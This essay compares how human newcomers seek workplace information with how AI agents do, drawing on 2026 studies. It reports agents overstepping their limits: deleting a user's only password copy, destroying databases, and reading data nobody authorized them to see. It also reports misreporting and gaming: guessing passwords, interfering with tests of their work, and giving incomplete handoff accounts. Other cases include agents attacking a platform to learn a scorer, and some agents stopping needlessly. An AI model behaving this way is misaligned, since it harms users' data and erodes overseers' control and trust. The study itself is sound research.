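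This conclusion may be too harsh, because using a leaked solution looks like cheating and some of the agents may have been right not to use it. But if it holds for ordinary surprises, it describes a serious weakness in a tester, since the point of a test is that the result may be unexpected. Training may contribute to the problem. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) let agents explore three environments for up to 100 steps without a task and counted the important places, objects and states they discovered. The results suggest that rewarding agents for finishing tasks makes their exploration narrower.

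### What the system permits and what people accept

If the payment goes through, the agent has learned only that the accounting system permits it. But the department may still require two approvals and rely on people to remember to get them.

Suppose half of departments want one approval for small invoices and half want two, and 30% of those wanting two have set their software to block payments with only one. If a payment with one approval goes through, the chance that the department wants two falls only from 50% to 41%, whereas a refusal for lack of a second approval would have shown that it wants two.

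The software's settings may be wrong as well. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of research on controlling what agents can do, found that every enforcement method it covered assumes that somebody has written the permissions correctly. But somebody may have given the agent broad access because narrow access takes longer to set up. Even correct permissions don't settle what the agent should do, since an agent that needs permission to release payments for one task may also release a payment nobody wanted during another.

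Such actions can look helpful. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads someone's bank activity to help with a travel budget. The information is relevant, but the person never authorized the agent to look at it.

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents overstep in this way. They built 500 harmless tasks that an agent could complete without doing anything the user hadn't authorized. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old file with the only copy of some passwords. A cautious agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest. Three of the four coding agents in their illustration also deleted the passwords.

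The researchers ran some tasks both with and without a paragraph stating what the user had agreed to. Claude Code never overstepped when the paragraph was included, but did in 17.1% of runs without it. So the agent could keep to written limits but was worse at inferring unwritten ones, which are the kind newcomers test.

The software around the model made an even bigger difference. Agents in OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2–4.5% of runs, compared with 5.4–27.7% in three more permissive products. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product.

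Overstepping resembles the accidental limit testing of newcomers who start their jobs remotely. It isn't Garfinkeling, because there is no sign that these agents wanted to see how anyone would react. Those newcomers learn from the reaction, but an agent that has finished its task may never find out how people reacted. The damage can also be much worse than an awkward moment. Qu and colleagues mention a Replit agent that destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025 and a Cursor agent that erased a company's live database and its backup in 2026.

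### When agents keep trying

A newcomer who gets a clear reaction can stop testing. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined whether agents stop once they get a clear answer from software. They took 102 solvable programming repairs and introduced problems such as locked files, a full disk or a missing package. Six of the 12 problems were lasting barriers that required outside help. Others kept the agent from testing its repair, cleared up after a retry or two, or involved a report of a bug that was already gone. Eight models produced 19,371 trajectories, each limited to 80 steps.

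For each lasting barrier, the researchers defined what evidence should be enough for the agent to realize it needed help. With a locked file, for example, the system must refuse a change to the file, and the agent must also either see that another account owns it or fail to change its permissions. The researchers then used a set of rules to find the step in each trajectory where the agent had this evidence.

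Agents got enough evidence in 98.6% of the runs with lasting barriers, after an average of 7.5 steps. They then made an average of 38.9 more tool calls. Only 20.3% stopped within ten steps of having the evidence, and 34.0% continued to the limit. The agents could have stopped honestly, because the submission tool let them report that they hadn't verified the repair.

In a second set of runs, the researchers added a tool for handing the problem to a human, with instructions to use it for lasting problems the agent couldn't fix. The average number of later calls fell to 17.5, and the share of runs reaching the limit fell to 6.7%. The effect varied greatly by model:

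| Model | Calls after enough evidence | Change with the tool | Runs reaching a limit | Change with the tool (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 10.5 | −8.9 | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.1 | −6.8 | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 14.6 | −0.9 | 0.6% | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 21.9 | −4.2 | 0.6% | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.2 | −42.4 | 40.5% | −40.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.5 | −30.4 | 48.8% | −36.6 |
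| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0 | −30.4 | 90.4% | −64.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 67.9 | −45.0 | 87.1% | −73.3 |

The overall average describes none of the models well, because four stopped fairly soon and four usually made dozens more calls. Programming ability doesn't explain the difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 67.6% of the tasks when nothing was blocking it, almost as many as GPT-5.6 Terra (70.6%), but was far more persistent. Qwen3-Coder 30B solved the fewest and rarely reached the limit.

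Persistence sometimes led to worse behavior. In 3.89% of runs, agents tried something clearly improper, such as guessing a password or interfering with the tests of their work, always after they had enough evidence to stop. The escalation tool reduced this to 0.68%. Part of the reduction may be due to shorter runs, which leave less time for improper attempts.

The tool also had side effects. One of the temporary problems cleared after two failed calls, but in ten of 816 runs the agent handed the task to a human without writing a repair. Nine of those runs were by GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate with that problem fell from 69.6% to 61.8%. Across all eight models, the rate hardly changed (60.0% without the tool and 59.1% with it).

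Agents almost always explained what was blocking them and what help they needed, but 35.7% of their handoff messages gave an incomplete account of what they had already done or checked. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, rated 74.1% of the messages good enough to act on. It gave its highest marks to messages written by the same model, although it wasn't told which model had written each one.

A tool alone was not enough for some models. Qwen3-Coder 30B asked for help in only 19.7% of its runs with lasting barriers. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues added a monitor that helped the model connect evidence it already had by collecting it from earlier steps, and reminded the model to consider what it could still do. Requests for help rose from 16.3% to 42.5%. The researchers removed the barrier whenever the agent asked for help, and successful repairs rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

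### Whether persistence is testing

The early steps of these runs do resemble testing. An agent tries to change a file, gets an error, and checks who owns it. Each response narrows down what is wrong.

The agent soon learns almost nothing from further attempts. Suppose half of all lost connections are temporary, and each retry has a 50% chance of succeeding if the loss is temporary. After three failures, there is still an 11% chance that the problem is temporary. After ten, the chance is about 0.1%, and another failure would barely change it.

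When the connection was permanently lost, Kimi K2.5 averaged 70.6 calls after it had enough evidence, and 79.3% of them exactly repeated an earlier call. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 74.0 calls, of which only 5.9% were exact repeats. Rewording a command was unlikely to change the response with the connection gone, although Haiku's calls look more exploratory.

Some of the later calls had a purpose. The researchers' rules identify when an agent has good reason to seek help, but don't prove that it has no other way forward. For example, an agent that can't install a missing package might reasonably try to write a substitute, but it would be trying to finish the job rather than learn where the limits are. An employee who had learned from an angry supervisor that small invoices need two approvals would be unlikely to pay another 39 with only one approval each. Chen and colleagues attribute the agents'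 persistence to training that rewards finishing.

Agents can also probe a system mainly for information. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that they seemed to do so mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

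### Systems answer at once

Testing limits has a partial counterpart in how agents deal with systems. Like newcomers, agents try actions and learn from the response. Newcomers do this partly because asking could hurt their standing with colleagues, while agents usually do it because trying a call is quick and a tool's instructions are often incomplete. Agents probed less when the escalation tool gave them an easy way to ask for help. This may mean that they also probe partly because asking is difficult, or they may just have been following their instructions to use the tool.

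Nobody appears to have shown an agent testing limits with people without being instructed to. An agent testing its manager would pay the invoice, check for a reaction, and adjust how it handled the next invoice. It could also test the relationship by sending the manager fewer drafts and seeing whether they complained.

Timing makes this kind of test difficult for an agent. Software returns an error within seconds, while the agent is still working, but a manager may not notice the payment until the following week, when the session is over. The agent will know about the complaint in its next session only if somebody has saved it. An agent with good notes could overcome this, but it would still risk the company's money to learn something it could have asked about.

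## Observing and surveillance

Paying the $4,200 invoice to see who complains is a risky way to learn a rule. The employee could instead watch how colleagues handle small invoices, without asking anyone or breaking anything. An agent can't watch colleagues in person, but it can read records of what they have done, often going back years.

### Watching a colleague and piecing things together

Observing starts with a target, such as an experienced colleague who is about to pay a $3,000 invoice.

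In surveillance, the employee isn't looking for anything in particular. They notice many things about the department, including the two returned payments and the grumble in a meeting, and only later use past experience to work out that these matter. This depends heavily on memory, because neither event meant much when it happened.

Both tactics appeal to newcomers because they can use them without anyone knowing. Bighash, Alexander and colleagues (2020), in *A Model of Social Eavesdropping in Communication Networks*, cite Hsieh's 2009 finding that people were more likely to use covert tactics such as surveillance than to ask the boss, because asking could make them look incompetent. Bighash and colleagues also suggest that a newcomer may learn more about a supervisor's leadership style by overhearing the supervisor with subordinates than by asking.

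Observation shows newcomers what people do but not why they do it. The colleague may have paid the $3,000 invoice on one approval because a manager approved the whole contract in January. An employee who copies this with another supplier has learned the wrong rule and is probably more confident than before.

Past experience can also mislead a newcomer who relies on surveillance. *Reclaiming the Social in Socialization* found that newcomers who got more explanations from insiders had more chances to test their early ideas and reproduced the organization's practices. Those who got few explanations relied more on previous experience and worked out practices for themselves. If an employee's last employer wanted two signatures on everything, seeing two payments returned may be enough to convince the employee that the new employer does too.

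### Whether reading a record is observing

Ramirez, Walther and colleagues, in *Information-Seeking Strategies, Uncertainty, and Computer-Mediated Communication* (2002), updated an older list of ways to learn about another person. The older list had three strategies:

- *Interactive* strategies involve dealing with the person directly, for example by asking questions.
- *Active* strategies involve getting the information elsewhere, for example from people who know the person.
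- *Passive* strategies involve watching unobtrusively. Online, this includes following a chat without taking part, or reading messages on which one has been copied.

They added *extractive* strategies, which include searching old mailing-list posts and newsgroup archives. These draw on "a vast storehouse of written comments generated by targets", many of whom never suspected that their words would be stored for years. The searcher can collect these comments without the target's knowledge.

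By this division, an agent that follows a team's chat as messages arrive is observing passively, while one that searches last year's approvals is using an extractive strategy. The boundary isn't sharp, since Ramirez and colleagues count reading the messages on a distribution list as passive. Their model was about getting to know people, not learning a job, and they proposed it without testing it.

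Even so, the distinction is useful. Reading a record resembles observing because the agent learns from what people did without involving them. Pringle treats looking through old request forms as observation. But a search mostly returns what the searcher thought to look for, while somebody who sits in an office also notices things they weren't looking for.

Records also leave out different things:

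| What the agent reads | What it shows | What it often leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Approval log | Who approved each payment, and when | Why they approved it, and any spoken approval |
| Code history | Each change, its author and perhaps a short explanation | What the author tried first and abandoned |
| Tickets (records of problems and requests) | Who handled the problem and how it ended | The phone call that settled it |
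| Old messages | What people wrote | Tone of voice, and whether they still think so |

The main advantage of records is their quantity. An agent can compare 300 small invoices and find that the ones with two approvals all came from new suppliers, a pattern that an employee who watched three payments would probably miss. An automatic log is also hard to distort in one's own favor, so it may be more reliable than a manager's account of what the department does.

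More records don't help if they all leave out the same thing. Suppose that before every small payment, the person paying asks a colleague "OK?" and waits for a nod. By custom, the department requires two approvals, but the log records only one. Reading another 300 entries wouldn't reveal the second, while an employee sitting nearby would learn the custom within a morning by watching.

The new accountants in Morrison's study relied on observation to learn about matters such as norms, but the records an agent observes tend to be best on technical questions. An agent's observation may therefore be weakest on the subjects that newcomers most need to observe.

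### The cost of searching

An agent has to know which record it needs before it can read it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, tested what happens when the instructions don't identify the record. They adapted 48 tasks, such as writing reports and setting folder permissions, and prepared seven versions of each. One version had full instructions, and in the other six the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing.

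Context here means the details needed to do the work, such as which sources to use. In a sales-report task, for example, the full instructions limit the agent to the authoritative source. The ambiguous version refers to "available task sources", and the version with missing context also leaves out how to submit the report.

Huang and colleagues paired five models with four harnesses, which are the software packages that connect a model to its tools. They ran each pair three times on every version, for 20,160 runs. A run succeeded if the agent completed the task and kept to all the constraints in the full instructions. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes, often a word or part of one:

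| | Completed | Kept to the constraints | Succeeded | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 106.9 |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 126.7 |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 119.5 |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181.1 |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166.0 |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 125.9 |
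| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138.1 |

Agents used the most tokens when context was missing or ambiguous. The increase averaged 66,600 tokens (about 59,000 with missing context and 74,000 with ambiguous context), yet agents succeeded much less often than with full instructions. Huang and colleagues think agents used some of the extra tokens to find and compare possible sources.

The agents might have done even worse without searching. The test was also strict. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that stopped to ask generally failed, and each run ended after 300 seconds. The scoring still required the output and steps from the full instructions, and an agent may have had no way to discover some of them.

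To estimate how much answers would have helped, the researchers took the runs in which an agent asked a question and replaced their results with the same agent's average result under full instructions. This raised the success rate from 27.8% to 34.4% with ambiguous context, and from 19.4% to 29.1% with missing context. Most of the loss remained because agents usually didn't ask. Across the six incomplete versions, they asked in 26.6% of runs with one harness and in 8.5–10.7% with the other three.

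The 0.0% for missing constraints is partly a product of the design. In one scheduling task, the full instructions forbid the agent to open certain protected files. The other version omits this ban and tells the agent to use any such material "that appears useful". An agent that followed those instructions broke a rule it had no way of knowing. The result still illustrates a limit of observation, since an agent cannot discover a rule by reading if the rule has left no trace.

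### Finding evidence in a company's files

*WorkWorlds* puts agents in a situation closer to a newcomer's, in a company that already has a history and where each employee can see only part of it. The researchers rebuilt a pharmaceutical company from a real company's records and changed the identifying details. For each run, they set the version of the files, the date and the agent's "seat", or job, which together determine what the agent can open. Agents in two of the six seats could see 775 files, very few of which mattered for any one task.

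Two industry experts wrote eight tasks based on real events. Each expert also picked out a small set of files for every task, usually about nine, as the designers of many benchmarks do. Three agents then did the tasks with everything the employee could see and with only the experts' files, for 192 runs in all:

| | Everything the employee could see | Files picked by an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Agent read the evidence it needed | 72.8% | 90.4% |
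| Grading criteria met | 68.0% | 76.7% |
| Criteria met when the agent had read the evidence | 84.2% | 82.7% |
| Files and records read per run | 28.6 | 15.2 |

Agents had trouble mainly with finding the right files, and the irrelevant ones did little harm once they had. When agents hadn't read the evidence, they met only 22–23% of the criteria in either condition. Some of the difference between agents that had read the evidence and those that hadn't may arise because evidence that is easy to find goes with criteria that are easy to meet, but the difference is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

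One task had the opposite result. Agents found the evidence equally often in both conditions but met 13.0 percentage points fewer criteria with the experts' files. The researchers suggest that the experts left out related records that would have helped the agents understand the evidence. This is only one task, but the explanation resembles how surveillance helps a newcomer, who understands a particular event better after noticing many other things.

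Nobody in the simulated company did anything while an agent was working, so the agents could read about the past but could not watch a colleague working.

### Agents that look for work to do

Some agents monitor a workplace without waiting for a task. *AutoBuddy*, from Microsoft, tests one meant to find out what its user ought to be doing and then do it. The agent first collects recent signs of the user's role and projects, then searches the user's mail, chats, calendar and files for requests, promises and follow-ups. It carries out each resulting task in a separate session.

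The researchers ran this agent with 17 different models in a simulated organization, where 120 tasks awaited 44 employees. Most of the messages and documents contained no task for the user. The overall score, which would be 1 if the agent found and correctly completed everything, ranged from 0.234 to 0.698. These are some of the results, averaged over three runs:

| Model | Tasks missed | Finished requests treated as open | Colleagues' requests taken on | Overall score |
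|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6.3 | 12.0 | 0.0 | 0.698 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.7 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 0.654 |
| Grok 4.7 | 7.0 | 68.0 | 2.0 | 0.635 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.3 | 7.0 | 0.3 | 0.541 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.7 | 38.0 | 71.3 | 0.234 |

The best models found nearly all the tasks, so they can pick out what matters from a large amount of office correspondence. Across all the runs, 60% of the false alarms were requests that somebody had already answered on an earlier day, and 28% were requests to a colleague. The agents rarely invented records, since 99.6% of those they cited existed, but they misjudged what real messages meant for their user. An email asking for a report looks the same after the report has gone out, so the agent has to connect it with a later message, much as an employee doing surveillance connects a returned payment with a grumble.

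Grok 4.7 got a high score despite reopening so much finished work because the benchmark doesn't have the agent act on its false alarms. In an office, 68 people might have received second answers to their questions.

GPT-6.1 Sol missed almost nothing, but in 41.0% of the tasks it attempted, it stopped to ask a question or said it was blocked. Models often did this when two requests on the same day concerned the same account, because they mistook separate jobs for conflicting rules. The benchmark counts stopping as a failure, although a real user could have cleared up the confusion in a sentence.

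The agent started each employee's day from scratch and looked for tasks once, although the researchers describe it as always-on. So the results don't show whether an agent that monitors the same office for months gets better at understanding it.

### What wide access misses

Google has tried a more persistent agent on its own staff. Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, studied Team Agent, which more than 20 teams used over five months. The agent had its own account, could read the chats, documents and bug reports that a team gave it access to, and often acted without being asked. The researchers, who had not helped build it, interviewed 17 people from 11 teams.

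Team Agent had some real successes. In one case, it found a design document that had been lost in a chat for a month, and the author finally got it approved. But it also misread a lot of what it had access to:

- It treated every file as equally current, and quoted old or speculative notes as if they were settled.
- It took differences between successive versions of a document for contradictions, and left a lot of comments about them, which took up many developers' time one morning.
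- It tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bugs, apparently because the vice president belonged to the team.
- It turned casual brainstorming into documents that nobody wanted or opened.
- It posted a link to an unfinished poster in the team's chat. The author had said it was looking good but didn't want anybody to see it yet.

In each case, the agent had the relevant record but didn't know how the team customarily treated it. Everyone on the team presumably knew which notes were out of date, but nobody had marked them. A human newcomer might make some of these mistakes too, but would probably notice a colleague wince at the second bug and stop tagging the vice president, rather than do it in 14 more.

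The study can't show how common such mistakes were, because seventeen interviews are too few and the researchers chose people to get a range of positive and negative experiences and opinions. The developers had also made Team Agent very forward to learn how people would react. A more reserved agent with the same access would cause less trouble because, even if it misunderstood just as much, it would act on fewer of its misunderstandings.

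### The people being watched

A newcomer sees and hears what happens nearby, while an agent may be able to read everything its permissions allow, including conversations from long before it arrived. The people in those conversations have a stake in whether the agent reads them, which is easy to overlook when its task is as routine as paying an invoice.

Bighash and colleagues model when people eavesdrop, which they define as gathering information from an interaction between two or more others who haven't expressly allowed it. Their definition excludes watching one person work, so it is narrower than Miller and Jablin's observing in that respect, but it includes reading old conversations online. Bighash and colleagues don't think eavesdropping is always wrong, and give the example of preschoolers who learn by listening to other children's questions.

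In the model, three things affect whether somebody eavesdrops:

- *Accessibility* is how easily the person can get at the conversation. More access makes eavesdropping more likely.
- *Information value* is how useful the person expects the conversation to be. A closed door can raise it, because people assume that whatever is behind the door must be worth hearing.
- *Social risk* combines how bad the consequences of discovery would be with how likely discovery is. More risk makes eavesdropping less likely.

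Nobody has tested Miller and Jablin's model on AI agents, but it suggests why agents need different limits from employees. Distance and walls restrict what an employee can overhear, and the fear of getting caught discourages the employee from trying. An agent with access to the whole chat archive faces no such physical barriers, and there is no evidence that it fears embarrassment. Its main limits are therefore its permissions and instructions.

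In principle, an agent is easier to catch than a person because its trajectory shows exactly what it read. But the people it read about usually can't see the trajectory. Two colleagues discussing a pay dispute can lower their voices when a new employee walks past, but they can't do that when an agent searches the conversation six months later.

Several of the Google staff felt watched. One said Team Agent felt like "big brother", and another felt the need to be "super positive all the time" because the agent sent people private messages about their tone. Some moved sensitive discussions, such as hiring, to chats the agent couldn't read. Qadri and colleagues point out that Team Agent collected and stored data in functionally the same way as the company's email and chat systems. People seem to have minded it more because it took part in their conversations and behaved like a colleague.

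The agent can become worse at its job if people take their frank conversations elsewhere. It loses the messages that would best explain how the team works and sees only the ones people write when they know it is reading.

Teams chose which folders Team Agent could open, could mark any message or document for it to ignore, and could remove the agent altogether. Its developers also kept what people told it privately out of its context for group chats. This protected confidences, but it also prevented the agent from quietly using private information to handle a group better, as a good project manager does. Participants doubted that fixed rules could determine which private information the agent should use in groups, because even engineers sometimes couldn't tell what they should share widely.

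Permission to read something is therefore a poor guide to what an agent should do with it. For the invoice, the agent has good reason to read the policy and the approval log. If those don't resolve it, the agent should ask the manager before reading colleagues' conversations. It should also check with the author before showing anyone a draft.

### Two partial counterparts

Reading records is a partial counterpart to observing for AI agents. An agent that looks up how a colleague handled a $3,000 invoice does much the same thing as an employee who watches the colleague, and it can do this for hundreds of invoices. But it misses gestures, reactions and anything else nobody recorded, including much of what newcomers watch for. Newcomers often observe because they would rather not ask, while agents read records because they are available and quick to read. Reading them also helps agents discover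 what to ask, as HiL-Bench showed. Nobody has shown that agents read more when their principals dislike questions.

Surveillance has a weaker partial counterpart only in agents set up to monitor a workplace. These agents read widely and combine scattered signs into a picture of what is going on, as Microsoft's does when it works out a user's projects. They do this because it is their job, not to hide their ignorance. They also have no previous workplace to compare with this one, only general knowledge from training and perhaps some saved notes. An agent that gets one task, searches for what it needs and stops has no real counterpart to surveillance, because it never notices the returned payments or the grumble.

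## How newcomers and agents choose among the tactics

The employee might learn whether a $4,200 invoice needs a second approval through any of the seven tactics, and so has to choose one. Miller and Jablin described what that choice depends on in their 1991 article. An agent usually has a narrower choice, between asking its principal and looking for the answer itself, and a mathematical model published in October 2026 gives the conditions under which it should do each. The two accounts have a lot in common, but they differ on why asking has drawbacks.

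### What a newcomer weighs up

Harrison summarizes five influences that Miller and Jablin thought would affect how newcomers seek information:

- *Uncertainty.* Newcomers seek more information when they are less sure what to do.
- *Social cost.* They weigh what a tactic might gain them against what it might cost them with other people.
- *The source.* Supervisors, coworkers and clients can all supply information, and so can the job itself, as when a payment comes back.
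- *The kind of information.* This can be referent (how to do the job), appraisal (how well one is doing it) or relational (how one stands with others).
- *Personality and setting.* People differ in temperament and past experience, and workplaces differ too.

In this account, uncertainty mainly affects how much information newcomers seek, while social cost affects how they seek it. An employee who finds it more embarrassing to ask the supervisor about approvals still needs to know about them. Miller and Jablin therefore expected higher social costs to push newcomers from overt questions toward covert tactics such as hints, disguised conversations and observing, which carry less risk of embarrassment because the newcomer doesn't openly ask for the information.

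Covert tactics have their own drawbacks. *New Employee Adaptation* (Smith, 1993), a master's thesis on people in roughly their first year in a job, distinguishes three drawbacks of seeking information. *Effort* is the trouble of finding somebody to ask or watching people closely. *Face* is the risk of looking incompetent. *Inference* is the work of figuring out what something means, and a supervisor's answer is usually easier to interpret than a colleague's behavior.

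The social risks of asking help explain why newcomers choose different tactics for different kinds of information. Newcomers can't do their job without knowing how, so Smith expected them to put up with some embarrassment to find out. Asking how well they are doing is harder, because it draws attention to work that probably isn't yet as good as an experienced colleague's. This suggests that newcomers will ask about procedures but watch for signs of how well they are performing, which is roughly what Morrison found among accountants.

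The source matters for a similar reason. Shin describes research in which newcomers found it risky to question supervisors and used indirect tactics with them. They were more direct with coworkers, whose status was closer to their own.

Later research, including Miller's 1996 experiment, supports the idea that social cost is one of several influences on which tactics newcomers choose. In another study, perceived social cost helped determine which tactics 200 new hires preferred and whom they questioned openly. That perceived cost depended partly on how much support they had and how the organization introduced them to the job, so an employer can probably reduce it.

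Age may also matter. Finkelstein, Kulas and Dages (2003), in *Age differences in proactive newcomer socialization strategies in two populations*, surveyed academic and retail newcomers three times. In both groups, older newcomers used covert tactics less than younger ones. Perhaps they worried less about looking inexperienced.

### A model of when an agent should ask

In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model an agent that lacks one piece of information. It can search existing records, ask a person, or work on parts of the task that don't depend on the answer. Time passes in periods, each long enough for one search or one unit of other work. The person is available in only some periods and answers at most one question in each. After asking, the agent can keep searching, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer first.

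The model assigns a penalty to each period of delay before the task is finished, each search, each notification that interrupts the person, and each answer the person gives. The agent should choose whatever minimizes the expected total penalty.

The agent doesn't know whether the answer is on record. Let *p* be the chance that it is, and *a* the chance that one search finds it if so. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is:

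q(k) = pa(1 − a)^k ÷ (1 − p + p(1 − a)^k)

The denominator is the chance of *k* failures in a row. That can happen because the answer isn't on record (1 − p), or because it is and every search missed it (p(1 − a)^k). The numerator is the chance that the answer is on record, *k* searches miss it and the next one finds it.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the approval rule for small invoices is written down, and that each search finds a written rule half the time. The first search has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the chance that the rule is written down drops from 60% to 43%, so the second search has a 21% chance. If the searches keep failing, the third has a 14% chance and the sixth only about 2%.

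Wang and colleagues use the same probabilities in an example where the agent has no other work left. A period of delay costs 1, a search 0.1 and an answer 1, and the person is available half the time. How soon the agent should ask depends on the cost of interrupting. The last column follows from the probabilities above:

| Cost of interrupting | Failed searches before asking | Tasks in which the agent ends up asking |
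|---|---|---|
| 1.5 or less | 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 1 | 70% |
| 8 | 3 | 47.5% |
| 60 | 6 | 41% |

When interruptions carry a small penalty, the agent asks immediately and searches while it waits. It stops searching after five failures because a sixth search would add a penalty of 0.1 and have only a 2% chance of avoiding a penalty of about 3, the total for an answer and an average wait of two periods.

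At the other extreme, where an interruption counts as much as 60 periods of delay, the agent still asks in 41% of tasks. The figure can't fall below 40%, the share of tasks in which the answer isn't on record, because the agent in the model never guesses. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Real agents do guess, so a developer who penalized questions this heavily might get more wrong payments as well as more searching.

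The model also starts from an agent that knows it lacks something, whereas agents often fail to ask because they haven't noticed the gap.

### Asking earlier when there is other work

An agent with other work to do may do better to ask earlier. This is surprising, because the other work might seem to give it time to search first. Wang and colleagues prove the result for a simple case in which one search is enough to show whether the answer is on record. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it is, and the person is again available half the time. Delay, interruption and an answer each cost 1, and a search costs 0.1. The expected total costs work out as follows:

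| | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with nothing else to do may as well search for the answer. If it has other work, searching delays that work, whereas the person can answer while the agent is working. An agent that still has to check the supplier's bank details should therefore ask about the second approval first and check the details while it waits.

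Asking first gains the agent very little in this example, and it raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. If an interruption were weighted at 1.1 instead of 1, the advantage would disappear. A company that slightly underestimates how much interruptions bother its managers could end up with agents that ask too soon.

The effect also appeared when agents could search repeatedly. An extra unit of work then raised the best number of human answers in at least 88% of the settings Wang and colleagues examined. They conclude that people shouldn't judge an agent only by how rarely it asks.

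### Several agents and one person

A finance manager might oversee several agents at once, and answering one keeps the others waiting. Companies already take this into account. Wang and colleagues mention that if staff are short, the restaurant-booking company OpenTable can adjust when its customer-service agents refer cases to people.

The most urgent question isn't always the best one to answer first. In one example, the person is always available, and one search shows whether an answer is on record. Task A is urgent, and its answer has a 75% chance of being on record. Task B is less urgent, and its answer has a 10% chance. If these are the only tasks, having the person answer A first is slightly better (6.10, compared with 6.14 for B, where lower is better).

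Adding task C, which is the least urgent but has no answer on record, makes it better to answer B first (7.36, compared with 7.65 for A, where lower is better). While the person deals with B, the agent working on A will probably find its own answer, which leaves the person free for C. An agent therefore can't tell how much priority its question deserves by looking only at its own task.

Wang and colleagues propose the Pairwise Coordination Policy, which adds up what each task would cost if it had a person to itself, then adds the extra cost for each pair of tasks that share a person. For example, suppose two agents can only wait for answers, one with a delay cost of 4 per period and the other 1. If the person is available half the time, the less urgent task waits an average of two extra periods, so sharing adds a delay cost of 2.

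The researchers tested the method on 864 invented cases with three or four tasks each, few enough to calculate the best possible result:

| How agents decide | Average cost above the best possible | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise Coordination Policy | 0.07% | 1.87% |
| Each decides as if it had the person to itself | 1.24% | 21.0% |
| Always ask, most urgent first | 30.9% | 236.2% |
| Work, search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138.3% |
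| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 330.9% |

The method's average cost was 18–31% lower than that of the three simple rules at the bottom of the table. Most of that saving comes from weighing questions against searches, which each agent can do by itself. Coordination saved only another 1.1% on average in these cases, but it saves more when more agents share a person, and the saving reached 12.1% in simulations with 48 tasks. All these cases follow the model's own assumptions, so they show that the method solves the model well but don't test whether offices work like the model.

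In a smaller test, agents built on GPT-6.1 Sol each had to choose the cheapest supplier that could meet a delivery deadline they hadn't been told. When the person was available only a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, an agent considering only its own task would never search. The coordinated agents did search, because each successful search freed the person to help another agent. They averaged 3.6 searches per set of four tasks and asked 3.0 questions instead of 4.0. This cut costs by an average of 11.2%, close to the 9.4% that the model predicted, though the saving varied widely across the ten sets.

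These agents made no mistakes in reading the documents or choosing suppliers, but the researchers' software controlled when they searched or asked. The study therefore shows how agents could choose tactics well, while Miller and Jablin were trying to predict how people actually choose them.

### Embarrassment and interruption

The two accounts can be compared term by term:

| | Newcomer | Agent in the model |
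|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | More uncertainty leads to more seeking | Each failed search makes the next less promising |
| Cost of asking | Looking incompetent or annoying someone | Interrupting the person and taking up their time |
| Cost of not knowing | Confusion about the job | Delay |
| Sources | Supervisor, coworkers, clients, the job itself | Records and one person |
| Kind of information | Referent, appraisal or relational | One missing requirement |
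| Individual differences | Personality and past experience | None in how an agent decides |
| Setting | The workplace and its customs | The person's availability and the other tasks |

Both accounts predict that people or agents will ask less as the drawbacks of asking grow, but only the human account predicts that they will conceal their information seeking. A hint takes at least as much of the manager's time as a plain question, and more if the manager misses the point. A disguised conversation takes longer still because it adds small talk. An agent trying to save the manager's time should therefore ask rarely but plainly. It will search more, which may look like a newcomer's discreet watching, but it has no reason to hide the search.

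Timing also affects interruption and embarrassment differently. A question disrupts a manager less when the manager is free, and asking five questions together may take less time than asking them separately. But a basic question may be just as embarrassing when the manager has time for it, and saving up five of them could make the embarrassment worse.

Newcomers and agents also differ in what they can undo by withdrawing a question. If the agent finds the approval rule before the manager replies, it can withdraw the question so the manager doesn't have to answer. A newcomer can do the same, but the supervisor has already learned that the newcomer didn't know the rule. The closest equivalent in the model is the burden of the notification, which the agent can't undo either.

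An experiment that nobody appears to have tried could separate the two motives. Suppose an agent could send questions under its own name or anonymously, and both kinds took the manager equally long to answer. If the agent used the anonymous route more when the manager reacted badly to questions, it would be behaving much as Miller and Jablin expected of newcomers. If only the manager's time mattered, the agent would have no reason to prefer either route.

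Uncertainty also needs more care with agents, because different kinds call for different responses. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had agents rate at each step how incomplete the request was, from 0 to 1, and how confident they were in their next action. They were supposed to ask for clarification if the incompleteness rating reached 0.5. An agent told only to "find me a shirt" should ask about color and size. If the request is complete but there are many similar shirts, the agent should look more carefully instead of asking.

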